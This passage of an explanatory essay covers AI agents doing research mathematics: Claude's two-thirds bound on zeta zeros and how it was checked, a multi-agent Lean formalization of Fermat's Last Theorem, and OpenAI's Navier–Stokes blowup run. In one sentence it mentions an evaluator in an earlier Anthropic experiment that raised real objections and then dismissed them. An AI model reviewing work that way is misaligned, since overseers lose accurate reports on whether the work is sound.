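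Rotating the axes turns the form into 3u² + v², a sum of squares. The coefficients 3, 1 and 0 are the eigenvalues of the matrix, and the number of non-zero eigenvalues, here 2, is its rank.

Two numbers give information about the rank without anyone having to work out the eigenvalues. The trace, tr A, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The sum of the squares of all the entries is tr(A²), and it equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Here they are 4 and 10. For a given sum, a fixed number of eigenvalues has the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, which gives

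(tr A)² ≤ rank(A) · tr(A²).

In the example, 16 ≤ 10 · rank(A), so the rank is at least 1.6 and, because it is a whole number, at least 2. If the trace is positive, the same bound holds for the number of positive eigenvalues, because negative eigenvalues lower the trace and raise the sum of squares.

*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) applies this to a much larger matrix. An identity due to André Weil connects sums over the zeros with sums over the primes. It defines a quadratic form and, for the N zeros between heights T and 2T, a matrix with about N rows. The matrix's trace is about N, and the sum of its squared entries is about 4N/3. Both can be computed from the primes without knowing where the zeros are, with errors that become negligible as T grows. Each distinct zero on the line contributes one positive square to the form, and each pair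 off the line contributes one positive and one negative square.

For 1,200 zeros, the trace is about 1,200 and the sum of squares is about 1,600, so the matrix has at least 1,200² / 1,600 = 900 positive eigenvalues. A pair of zeros off the line accounts for only one positive eigenvalue, so at most 300 pairs can be off the line. The other 600 zeros must be on it, which was E2's bound of one half.

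The improvement came from noticing that these 900 eigenvalues would all have to equal 4/3, which does not match how zeros contribute. If the zeros did not affect one another, each simple zero on the line would have an eigenvalue of 1. A pair just off the line would have a positive eigenvalue of about 2 and a negative one close to 0. With s zeros on the line and p pairs off it, the trace would give s + 2p = 1,200 and the sum of squares would give s + 4p = 1,600. Then p = 200 and s = 800, so two thirds of the zeros would be on the line. Pairs farther from the line would add more to the sum of squares, so the same total would allow fewer of them.

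Real zeros do affect one another, and the subagent's inequality shows that this cannot push the number on the line below two thirds. Let P be the part of the matrix that comes from zeros on the line and Q the part that comes from the p pairs. Then

rank(P) ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4p − tr((P + Q)²).

The first three terms on the right equal 4(tr P + tr Q) − 2(tr P + 2p). The two traces add up to about N, and tr P + 2p is at most N, because the trace of P is no larger than the number of zeros on the line. The right side is therefore at least 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3, and the rank of P can't exceed the number of distinct zeros on the line.

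A better choice of test functions lowers the 4/3 to about 1.3275, which raises the bound to 67.25%. Regrouping the terms shows that the same share of the zeros is also simple. According to Claude's paper, this method can reach at most about 68.2%, and going further would require information about pairs of primes that nobody had.

Bombieri observed in 2000 that the negative squares count pairs of zeros off the line. Claude's literature search found no earlier use of the positive squares together with the sum of squares. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a new idea and that this result seemed to provide one.

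### The checks and the errors they can catch

The numerical tests came first and continued throughout the run. Three separate programs built the matrix twice, once from primes and once from a few thousand known zeros, and the two versions differed by at most one part in a million. A wrong sign or a missing factor of 2π would have caused a much larger difference. All the known zeros at these heights lie on the line, so they could not be used to test what happens off it. The agents therefore artificially moved some zeros off the line and confirmed that the inequalities never gave a lower bound above the actual number of zeros on the line.

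Numerical tests can't confirm the limit of two thirds either. Establishing it takes a proof, because the error terms shrink very slowly. Between heights 1,000 and 2,000 they are still so large that the final inequality guaranteed only about half of the zeros.

Next the agents searched for counterexamples to the inequality. They tested 100,000 random cases and a few hundred more that a program had adjusted to come as close as possible to breaking it. The inequality held in every case. A search like this can quickly expose a false lemma, but it can miss a rare exception. The functions with known zeros off the line served as tests of the whole argument. Certifying too many zeros for any of them would have revealed an error in the proof, but the method certified too few to do so.

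The agents also downloaded 54 papers to check whether someone had already proved the result, since a correct proof may still be a rediscovery. Such a check can fail if the agents don't find the relevant paper or misjudge one they have read. Claude credited an important part of the calculation with primes to Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues, but Farzad Aryan had already proved the case Claude needed. Alpöge and Furman corrected the attribution.

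For the independent re-proof, a subagent received only the statement of the estimate for the primes. It proved the estimate in two different ways, and two other subagents separately re-proved the inequality for matrices. Anthropic describes this as re-proving the finding from scratch, but the paper reports re-proofs of only these two main steps. A re-proof can expose a gap that the original's wording obscures. However, the subagents were all copies of one model, so they could share a misconception, as with the votes on a false lemma discussed earlier.

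After ten rounds of internal review, Claude wrote that more of its own checking would add nothing and that the work "needs a human analytic number theorist." Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, then worked through the argument, shortened it and compared it with earlier research. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, two outside experts on the zeta function, read the manuscript on short notice. Experts can tell whether a theorem is new, whether its statement means what it seems to mean and whether its importance is exaggerated, but they can miss a technical error in a long calculation. The first version of the paper named Claude as its only author. The later version lists Alpöge and Furman as authors, who take responsibility for the content, and states that Claude discovered and wrote the argument.

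A month later, Lamzouri (2026) provided a more independent human check in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*. After finding the main mechanism of Claude's proof "not immediately transparent", Lamzouri obtained the same percentages by replacing the large matrix with a single inequality about functions. Lamzouri also proved that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both. The new proof still relies on the earlier work on primes, so it does not independently test that part.

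Meanwhile Claude and Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, wrote the proof in Lean. The finished code contains no `sorry`, depends only on the three standard axioms and passed Comparator. Of the six checks, this one tests the proof's logic most thoroughly. It covers the error terms that numerical tests cannot check, and it would have failed if the proof had a hidden use of the Riemann hypothesis. The code also proves the facts about primes that the argument uses, instead of assuming them.

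A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is faithful. It means that for every ε > 0, once T is large enough, at least 2/3 − ε of all the zeros between heights T and 2T are simple and lie on the critical line. A companion theorem has the larger constant. The definitions take only a few lines, but to see that they are sound, a reader has to know that any finite stretch of the strip contains only finitely many zeros. The functions that count zeros return 0 for an infinite set, so if there were infinitely many zeros between two heights, the theorem would reduce to the claim that 0 is at least 0.

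Lean also didn't check everything in the paper, though the unchecked parts don't affect the main theorem. Alpöge and Furman base their bound of 81.1% for an average over a family of related functions on independent derivations outside Lean. The ceiling of 68.2% relies partly on numerical bounds that Lean's kernel did not verify. The paper's account of earlier results is also unchecked. It gives 5/12 (about 41.67%) as the previous record for zeros that are both simple and on the line, while Lamzouri puts that record at 40.75%.

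### What one run can show about scaffolds

Sumner left the mathematics to Claude, whereas in the Hanoi experiment people supplied the strategy and the model only carried it out. The main agent divided an open problem into lines of attack and wrote the instructions for each. The main agent did not foresee the successful route, but E2 recognised a useful result it had not been looking for. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that this was evidence of AI doing research rather than solving problems that people feed into it.

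It is much harder to tell why the second session succeeded. Claude had the first session's record of failures and more encouragement, and its subagents pursued their ideas much further. Claude may also just have been lucky. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism, and used a similar prompt when Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, another well-known problem. Neither account includes a comparison run without the encouragement. Sumner also contributed more than encouragement, by asking the question that started the search for a better bound than one half.

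Luck could explain much of the result. Two of the 45 subagents that looked for ideas or contributed them made the key steps, and the second started from what the first, E2, had found. The result therefore depended on one unexpected discovery. If each of 45 independent subagents had a 1 in 45 chance of making it, about 36% of repeated runs would end without it. One success is too little to estimate the real chance, which could be much lower.

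The problem was also unusually well prepared, since Goldston and Suriajaya had identified the missing step and the other parts of the proof were in print. A strong model with a simple scaffold might have found the same step if someone had directed it to that gap. Separating the causes would require giving the same model the same problem without subagents, trying a weaker model in the full scaffold, and repeating each arrangement several times with and without the encouragement. Alpöge and Furman offer their advice only tentatively, "as a sample of one".

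The reviewers' contribution is easier to see. They had specific faults to look for, unlike the evaluator in Anthropic's programming experiment, which raised real objections and then dismissed them. Copies of the model acting as referees also improved the result. The first circulated draft claimed only that half of the zeros are simple and on the critical line, and the referees noticed that the same inequality gives two thirds. However, the argument the reviewers approved was correct, so we can't tell from this run how often they would catch a convincing argument that was wrong.

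## Fermat's Last Theorem formalized by a team of agents in eleven days

The whole task for Fermat's Last Theorem was to write mathematics about thirty years old in Lean, whereas Claude's result on the zeta function was new mathematics and its Lean proof came afterwards. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap. Wiles took a year to close it, in the end with help from a former student, Richard Taylor. The 129-page proof appeared in May 1995.

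Those pages rely on decades of earlier research, which a human reader can look up or take on trust. Lean accepts a citation only if someone has already written the cited theorem in Lean, and most of the theorems Wiles needed were missing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to add them since 2024. Earlier in 2026, he told Science News that a tool that could do the job quickly might emerge within five years (*Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*). On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) that a team of Claude agents had finished the job in 11 days.

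The proof works by contradiction. Every n from 3 upwards is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and a solution for n = 15 would also give one for n = 3, because a¹⁵ = (a⁵)³, so it is enough to rule out 4 and the odd primes. A solution for a large enough prime p would give an elliptic curve (a curve whose equation sets y² equal to a cubic in x) with very unusual properties, called the Frey curve. Wiles proved that curves of this kind are modular, meaning that the coefficients of some modular form, a highly symmetric function, give the number of solutions of the curve's equation modulo almost every prime. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then produces another modular form, of a type so restricted that none exists, so the solution to Fermat's equation can't exist either. Ribet's step needs a result of Barry Mazur about the Frey curve, and Wiles's argument starts from a theorem of Robert Langlands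 and Jerrold Tunnell. The Lean proof had to include all of this too.

### Why the first attempts failed

The agents in the first attempts made some early progress, but according to Anthropic they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. Some of their code was still useful and makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting generated boilerplate, which is roughly 700,000 lines.

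One way to divide a large formalization among agents is to write the whole argument into a shared set of files, mark each gap with `sorry`, and have the agents fill the gaps. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this approach. Whenever a lemma changes, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with one another. Earlier projects with thousands of agents kept changes consistent by sending them all through a single queue, which became the bottleneck.

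Limited memory makes this harder, because an agent depends on its notes after compaction. Choi's status file was enough for one agent building one program. A file describing thousands of half-finished lemmas would hardly fit in a context window, and the work of dozens of agents would make it out of date almost immediately.

### Cards, sketches and the dependency graph

Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia built Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics. It keeps each project's state outside the agents, in a form that Lean can check. Peng, who also works at Anthropic, started the Fermat project to see whether Claude could make any progress on it.

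Each theorem has a card containing its statement in Lean (ending in `sorry`), the files it needs, and a description in ordinary language. Nobody can change a statement after publication. On the public platform, a person first confirms the main statements of each project, with the help of an agent that translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics.

Proofs are stored in separate files. A proof has to declare a theorem called `solution` whose type is exactly the type of the statement on the card, and it can't contain `sorry` or new axioms. To show that a statement is false, an agent can submit a proof of its negation.

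A proof can also import other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. It shows that the target follows from the imported statements, which become its child lemmas. An agent can work on a child without downloading or compiling the parent. When the last child has a proof, the platform marks the parent as proved. This works because the statements are fixed. If an agent could weaken a child lemma to make it easier to prove, the parent's sketch might stop working, and other agents might not notice for days.

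The cards and sketches together form a dependency graph, with the final theorem at the top and the unproved statements at the edges. A new agent can request an open statement from the platform, read its card and begin without knowing the project's history. Agents can also search the descriptions for a theorem they need, and are instructed to do so before adding a new one.

### The sensitivity conjecture as an example

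Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the sensitivity conjecture, a problem in computer science that Hao Huang solved in 2019 by proving a theorem about cubes. Each corner of an n-dimensional cube corresponds to a string of n zeros and ones, and two corners are neighbours, joined by an edge, if their strings differ in exactly one place. You can choose half of the corners without choosing any two neighbours, for example by taking every string with an even number of ones. Huang proved that if you choose even one corner more than half, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours, or at least 10 in 100 dimensions.

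On Prove2Me, a sketch derives this theorem from four child lemmas:

- A certain matrix Aₙ, with a row and a column for each corner, has the eigenvalue √n for half of its eigenvalues and −√n for the other half.
- The entries of Aₙ are 1 or −1 where an edge joins two corners, and 0 elsewhere.
- If you delete k rows of a symmetric matrix and the k matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (k + 1)-th largest eigenvalue of the original. This is Cauchy's interlace theorem.
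- If a symmetric matrix has entries of 1, −1 or 0, with 0 wherever no edge joins two points, its largest eigenvalue is no greater than the largest number of neighbours any point has.

For a square, n = 2 and the corners are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The matrix is

```
      0   1   1   0
A₂ =  1   0   0   1
      1   0   0  -1
      0   1  -1   0
```

Its eigenvalues are √2, √2, −√2 and −√2. Choosing three corners means deleting one row and one column, so the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least the second largest of the original four, which is √2. By the last lemma, some chosen corner has at least √2 ≈ 1.41 chosen neighbours, and so at least two. A square shows this directly, since any three corners include one that is next to the other two.

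The general case works the same way. Choosing 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 of the 2ⁿ corners deletes 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rows, and the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest eigenvalue of Aₙ is still √n. The sketch contains this short argument and leaves the lemmas for agents to prove separately. An agent proving Cauchy's interlace theorem doesn't need to know anything about cubes, and other projects that need the theorem can reuse the proof.

Elsewhere in the project, one agent built a sketch on a lemma called `gotsman_linial`, and another agent proved the lemma false because it lacked a boundary condition. Since nobody can edit a card, the first agent published a corrected lemma under a new name, and that version completed the branch.

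### The run

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, dates the successful run from the early hours of 7 August 2026 to about 10 p.m. on 17 August, US Eastern time. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote the statements, reviewed one another's statements and proved them. The final proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, or about 200,000 per theorem in the final proof.

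The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. One agent had estimated that a step of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem would take weeks, but on the tenth day another completed it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because one of its own earlier proofs already contained the hard part. The agents also underestimated some work. One expected a lemma to take a few days, but the proof turned out to need Ribet's theorem, which had been estimated to take months.

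Ribet's theorem and the central part of Wiles's argument were still incomplete on the last evening. When an agent proved the last open statement, the platform marked its parent as proved, then the parent's parent, and so on up the graph, reaching Fermat's Last Theorem at the top within seconds.

People wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. Their instructions were comments on priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", and encouragement. But the agents drew on a lot of earlier human work. They followed a 1995 exposition of the proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, took the first reduction from Buzzard's project, and adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier formalization of the theorem for regular primes. Buzzard explains in *FLT* (Xena, 2026) that the argument with the Frey curve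 covers only primes from 17 upwards. The smaller odd primes are all regular, so the earlier formalization covers them.

The agents divided the proof into lemmas themselves, but this was much easier than planning a new proof because experts had already explained this one in detail.

It is harder to say how much Prove2Me contributed to the success. According to Anthropic, the successful run also had a new harness and some of the code from the failed attempts, and Anthropic does not name the model used in those attempts. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes the platform as the only thing that changed between failure and success, which Anthropic's account does not support. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own evidence. Six agents on two consumer subscriptions used the platform to formalize a textbook in 151,000 lines, whereas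 an earlier project used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 of computing to produce 130,000 lines. But the two projects formalized different books, and the newer one had stronger models.

The cost of the Fermat run is also uncertain. The Next Web multiplied the output tokens by Fable 5.1's list price and got $300,000. It offers this figure only as an illustration, since Anthropic ran its own model. The figure also excludes input tokens, which accumulate quickly in an agent loop. Smaller projects cost much less. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to run agents that formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

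### Two false lemmas on the last day

Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. This review mainly saved effort, since Lean keeps such errors out of the final theorem anyway. No agent can prove a false lemma, so a sketch that relies on one stays incomplete, and if a lemma is true but too weak, the sketch that needs it won't compile. But without the review, agents could spend days trying to prove a false lemma, or build a whole branch on a flawed one.

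On the morning of 17 August, an agent reported that a lemma it had approved as a reviewer was false. It had argued that one case was fine instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

The second error was discovered at 8:25 that evening, about an hour and a half before the run ended. It involved maps into objects like elliptic curves, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by r means adding r copies of it. A reviewing agent had approved a lemma by reasoning, roughly, that if applying f and then multiplying by r always gives the same result as applying g and then multiplying by r, then f and g are the same map.

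Angles on a circle show why this is wrong. If f leaves every angle x unchanged and g adds 180°, then doubling the results gives 2x and 2x + 360°, which are the same angle, although f and g are different maps. The agent had cancelled on the wrong side. Cancelling is valid when the doubling comes first. If f(2x) = g(2x) for every x, then f and g are equal, because every angle is double some angle.

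Another agent objected to the lemma. The reviewer rechecked its argument and found a counterexample like the one with angles, in which g adds a point that multiplication by r sends to zero. The lemma would have been true if its statement had required maps to respect addition, which adding 180° does not. The reviewer wrote "I MISSED this" and decided to post a correction.

Less than three hours earlier, a Claude agent had made the same mistake in its own work and corrected it a few lines later. The copies may share this weakness, but here another copy still caught the error. We can't tell how often that happened, because Claude chose most of the published excerpts and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in them.

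### Why "Proved" was not the final check

When the platform marked the theorem as proved, someone on the team asked in the chat whether it was now fully formalized. An agent replied that the honest description for now was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The reason was that Prove2Me compiles each proof separately. When it checks a parent, the child lemmas are only statements followed by `sorry`, and it checks each child's proof in a separate computation. On the evening of 17 August, no single computation had yet checked the whole proof from Lean's axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem. The result depended on the platform having matched some 30,000 pieces correctly. If one file proved lemma A from lemma B and another proved B from A, both files would compile, but neither lemma would have been proved. The platform's bookkeeping should prevent such a loop, but an independent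 check shouldn't have to rely on it.

The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform. A day later it built the whole tree as one Lean project, a job that an agent had expected to take about a week. That build fails if the code contains a `sorry` or if the final theorem depends on any axiom other than the three standard ones. The build also derives Mathlib's statement of the theorem from the version on the card.

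The team then ran Comparator, which confirmed that the theorem matched a separate reference file and rechecked the entire proof with Lean's kernel. An independent checker called nanoda, which reimplements the kernel in another programming language, also accepted every declaration. The team had modified nanoda to run faster but left its type-checking rules unchanged.

Buzzard compiled the code and ran Comparator as well. The Next Web reports that he also asked an agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, because people had recently found soundness bugs in Lean. There were about 100 such lines, and they defined a harmless shortcut for writing proofs.

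A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, but that is unusually easy here. The statement covers natural numbers a, b and c greater than 0 and an exponent of at least 3, so it avoids the problem with zero in Buzzard's false version. It uses only addition, powers and inequality, so a reader can check it with school mathematics, without understanding the definitions deeper in the proof.

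Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared selected parts of the code with the original papers, using one AI agent to make each comparison and a second to challenge it. Many of the intermediate results turned out to be special cases or to use different definitions. For example, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor call an elliptic curve modular if there is a suitable map to it from a geometric object called a modular curve. The Lean definition requires only that the coefficients of a modular form match the curve's solution counts at most primes. Asher found no proof in the code connecting the two definitions, but also established no mathematical error. These differences don't weaken the final theorem, because the kernel checked that the definitions work together. However, anyone who wants to use Ribet's theorem in other work can't assume that the repository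 proves it in its usual form. The repository's documentation includes a warning against citing these intermediate results as formalizations of the general theorems.

### The cost of maintaining 13 million lines

The separation that let agents work in parallel also made the finished code repetitive. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib. The median file has 63 lines, while Mathlib's has 186. Prove2Me gives each theorem one file for its statement and another for its proof, and these make up about 59,000 of the files.

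The proof files also contain about 533,000 helper lemmas, or 18 for every theorem. These lemmas have no cards, so agents couldn't find them by searching the platform and often proved the same lemma again. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and about a fifth of all lines are copies. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

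Building everything takes five hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores. Buzzard found that this was nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib takes, although the formalization has only about six times as many lines. Lean normally stops a proof that exceeds a set limit on computation. Mathlib has five exceptions to this limit, while about 11,700 files in the formalization override it, some raising it to 2,000 times the default and others removing it.

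When the team moved the code from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and updated Mathlib to match, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%) changed, and 5,672 (19% of the total) needed individual repair. The old files still compile with the old version of Lean, but someone has to keep the proof up to date if it is to be combined with new work, and the next upgrade may require thousands more repairs. Agents can presumably make most of them, but the amount of work depends on how much code there is, so removing the duplicates would save work at every later upgrade as well as making the build faster.

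The code is also very hard to read as mathematics. Anthropic removed the agents' notes before publication because they mixed mathematical explanations with project bookkeeping. The remaining code has no comments and many machine-generated names. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what would prevent the proof from going into Mathlib. Claude listed most of these faults and suggested that people write new versions of the useful parts, using the agents' files as a reference.

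### Buzzard's verdict and the human-led project

Buzzard writes on Xena that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the work. He was already 99.9% sure the theorem's proof was correct, and most number theorists were completely sure. The agents followed the early literature and added no new ideas.

Buzzard thinks the run matters because it shows that AI can now formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics from beginning to end. He expects mathematicians to formalize new research as they produce it, which would make refereeing less painful and show what papers assume when they rely on results "known to the experts". He worries about the literature of the Langlands program, a large area of number theory, where such checks might find serious gaps. His expectation seems reasonable, although the evidence so far comes from one of the most carefully studied proofs in mathematics.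 To formalize a recent paper with a gap, the agents would first have to notice that a step was missing, and perhaps repair it.

Buzzard's human-led project has a £1 million grant until September 2029 and is following a modern route that Richard Taylor planned, according to the project's page, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* explains that its aim, unlike that of Claude's agents, is to show by 2029 that the theorem follows from results known in the 1980s. The project assumes those results for now, including Mazur's theorem. Claude's agents proved that theorem in the form they needed, and in that respect they went further than Buzzard had promised to.

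Under his grant, Buzzard has also committed to adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, in general forms that other people can use, and to writing an interactive document that lets readers explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document. Additions to Mathlib depend on human reviewers, because the library does not accept reviews by AI. The Next Web reports that about 3,000 proposed additions are open and that more than 600 of them are in the active review queue.

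## OpenAI's 10,000-agent run on the Navier–Stokes problem

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI set agents to work on unsolved problems, including the six open Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Unlike the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, these agents had no published proof to follow. After 88 hours they had settled one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 agents were active at once in the group that found the proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the run worked.

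### Can a moving fluid reach infinite speed?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. For a fluid that nobody can compress, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each place and time. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as the flow carries it along. The right side contains friction (ν is the viscosity), the push from differences in the pressure p, and any outside force f, such as gravity. The second equation means that fluid never accumulates anywhere.

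The term (u · ∇)u multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change in space, so fast motion can produce faster motion. A much simpler equation shows where this might lead. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, its value at time t is 1/(1 − t). It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it has no finite value at t = 1. Mathematicians call this blowup in finite time.

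The open question was whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps or kinks even in its derivatives, can reach infinite speed in finite time, which is called blowup. Viscosity works against blowup by evening out differences in speed, and in two dimensions blowup can't happen. A real fluid can't reach infinite speed because it consists of molecules, so a blowup in the equations would show that they stop describing the fluid at that point.

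Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*. It asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| | Infinite space | Space that repeats in every direction |
|---|---|---|
| Every smooth flow stays smooth if no outside force acts on it | A | B |
| Some smooth flow breaks down, and a smooth outside force may act on it | C | D |

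Fefferman wanted to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Because of this leeway, the two rows are not exact opposites. A blowup with or without a force would prove C, but only a blowup without a force would disprove A.

### A vortex that tightens forever

OpenAI's agents proved C and D. According to the main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force that starts a fluid moving from rest and makes its speed grow without limit as time approaches 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The motion stays within a bounded region, so the same flow also fits inside one cell of a repeating space, which proves D.

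Finding a force that produces a given flow is easy, because the force is whatever is left over when the flow is put into the equations. If the flow blows up, the leftover normally becomes infinite too. The agents had to find a flow for which individual terms in the equations become infinite but cancel so precisely that the leftover stays smooth.

The flow is a vortex in which fluid spirals inward and escapes along the axis. If τ is the time left before the speed becomes infinite, the radius of the vortex shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), while its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The speed can become infinite without infinite energy because the volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows. For example, if h = 0.005 and τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius shrinks by a factor of 100 and the height by a factor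 of about 95, while the speed rises by a factor of about 105. The volume is then about 955,000 times smaller and the square of the speed about 11,000 times larger, so the energy of the vortex falls by a factor of about 87.

The forces don't balance at the edge of the vortex, where it meets the slower fluid outside, and an external force that made up the difference would become infinite. The agents added rings of small ripples, which a tiny external force starts and which then grow by drawing energy from the vortex. The ripples carry momentum in just the amounts needed to cancel the infinite part. After many further corrections, the remaining force is the smooth one in the theorem.

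### Blowup without a force

Most experts leave the force f out when they write down the problem, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, because they assumed it made no difference to whether a flow could blow up. Some might therefore say that the proof uses a loophole. The objection has some mathematical merit, because a blowup with a force may depend on pushing the fluid in exactly the right way, whereas a blowup without one would come from the fluid alone.

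Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, came up with the idea of using the force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined infinitely many smooth flows, or layers, into a single flow that blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of the forces was not smooth enough for the prize problem.

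The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a version of this method for the Euler equations with a smooth force. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that experts now widely expected Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force and thought it should be possible without one.

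On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without force, written with heavy use of AI and accompanied by a Lean formalization. Tao (2026) outlines the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to construct an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof settles the question in the form most experts had in mind and takes a different approach from OpenAI's vortex.

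### From six problems to one

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones and a few other important problems. They divided the agents into groups. Each agent could message others in its group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

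Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on A and B and others on C and D. This ensured that agents worked on both possible answers, because an agent with a free choice might drift towards whichever answer its training made more plausible. It also meant that some agents studied flows with an outside force from the start.

The researchers had also added some easier problems, including whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without a force. Nearly 100 agents settled this in about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* gives the proof, which also builds a flow in layers. A ripple such as sin(1000x)/1000 changes the velocity by at most a thousandth, but its slope reaches 1. Each stage of the proof adds a much finer ripple than the last, and the existing flow stretches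 it until it is steep enough to amplify the next. The ripples start so small that together they form a smooth initial flow, yet after a finite time the slopes become infinite.

This result led the researchers to consider Navier–Stokes the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. The agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first of them started, so the enlarged effort lasted at most about 38 hours. The ripples at the edge of the vortex also grow by drawing on the flow around them. The agents may have taken this idea from the Euler proof, but OpenAI doesn't trace where individual ideas came from.

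### Merging what the groups had found

Groups that work separately can't use one another's discoveries, though they also don't copy one another's mistakes. OpenAI's researchers first encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they had Codex collect the most useful insights from each group and put these into new prompts themselves. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof received such prompts. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared their role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", as Metz reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

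A small calculation shows how much merging might help. Suppose a proof needs two ideas, and each of 20 groups has a 10% chance of finding each idea, independently. A single group has a 1% chance of finding both, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 18%. Pooling the results lets the two ideas come from different groups, which raises the chance to about 77%. OpenAI published no such probabilities, and real ideas are rarely this independent.

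The calculation also assumes that whoever pools the results can recognise the two good ideas among everything else. The Fermat agents shared a dependency graph in which Lean had checked every completed piece, but Codex was merging informal ideas, which can be wrong. If a merged prompt contains a false lemma, every group that receives it may build on it, and the groups' independence no longer protects them from sharing an error. Merging early can also leave all the groups pursuing the same approach before any of them has explored much.

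### What the run cost

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens in solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The totals for all the problems were 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens. The Navier–Stokes output is roughly 100 billion words, about 22 times the output of the Fermat run and more than 4,000 times that of Claude's two sessions on the zeta function. The finished paper is 165 pages long.

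The programmer Simon Willison estimated the cost from public prices in a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). At the list price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time, 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million. That is $50 per million tokens, so the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would come to

130,000 × $50 = $6.5 million.

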